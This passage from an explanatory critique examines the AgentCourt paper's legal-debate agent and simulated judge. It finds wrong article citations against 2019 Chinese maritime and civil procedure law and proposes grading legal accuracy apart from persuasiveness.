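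These results are only partly relevant to court. The raters decided whether a text was a good opening speech, and no opponent replied to it. A debater also doesn't have to cite the correct article of a statute.

### Two citations of Article 57

In the shipment case, *AgentCourt*'s trained agent argued that freight agents had released the plaintiff's cargo without permission. The paper presents the speech as a success, saying it "accurately cites relevant provisions" such as Article 57 of the maritime law and Article 57 of the Civil Procedure Law.

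The case number dates from 2019, so the laws in force that year apply. The maritime law is the National People's Congress' *Maritime Code of the People's Republic of China* (1992), which took effect in July 1993. The revised version, *The Maritime Code of the People's Republic of China* (2026), is too recent to apply. The procedural law is the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国民事诉讼法* (2017), the Civil Procedure Law as amended in June 2017. It was next amended in December 2021, according to the history printed in the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国民事诉讼法* (2023).

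| Article | What the speaker cited it for | What it covered in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime Code, Article 57 (agent) | A carrier is liable for losses caused by its improper conduct | Caps a carrier's liability for losses from late delivery, normally at the freight charge for the delayed goods |
| Civil Procedure Law, Article 57 (agent and judge) | The losing party pays the court fees | Guardians act for people who lack the capacity to take part in a lawsuit |
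| Civil Procedure Law, Article 60 (judge) | The plaintiff must prove that its expenses were reasonable | A party must notify the court in writing if it changes or ends its representative's authority |

Neither of the agent's citations supports its argument. The maritime article limits liability, so it would have been more useful to a carrier defending the claim. It also concerns delay, whereas the plaintiff complained that someone had released the cargo without permission. In the English text of the *Maritime Code of the People's Republic of China* on a Chinese maritime court's website, Article 46 makes a carrier liable for loss or damage while it has charge of the goods, and Article 71 describes its duty to deliver them against the bill of lading, the document that entitles the holder to collect them. Applying even those provisions to freight agents would take some argument, because the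 agents might not count as carriers.

The agent's claim about court fees may be correct as a general rule, but Article 57 is the wrong authority. Article 118 covers court fees and leaves the details to separate rules.

The simulated judge repeated the mistaken citation about fees and also wrongly cited Article 60 for the duty to prove one's claims, which was in Article 64 at the time. That duty is now in Article 67, which in 2019 covered the court's power to collect evidence, so a grader has to know which year's law applies. The judge also declared the judgment final and immediately effective, although the 2017 law normally gave parties 15 days to appeal and required the court to tell them so.

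Translation may have introduced the wrong article numbers, but the paper's own discussion of the case repeats both references to Article 57. This case may not have been among the 40 that the law firm's reviewers saw, so there is no evidence that they missed these errors. The praise for the citations comes from the paper itself.

*AgentCourt*'s marking scheme makes citation errors easy to overlook. Its mark for professional knowledge covers both accurate citation and clear expression, so a fluent speech can win the mark while citing the wrong article of law. The mark is also a win, tie or loss relative to the opponent, so an agent can win without one correct citation if the opponent cites nothing or makes more mistakes.

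Researchers could mark persuasiveness and legal accuracy separately. Lawyers would compare the speeches as before. Another grader would list every citation and check against the official text for the relevant year whether the article exists, supports the statement, and applies to the facts. A program can check whether the article exists, but the other two checks need a lawyer, or a model grader that lawyers have tested on the same kind of decision. In the shipment case, the agent could still have won the debate, but its score of zero out of two for its Article 57 citations would have appeared beside the result.
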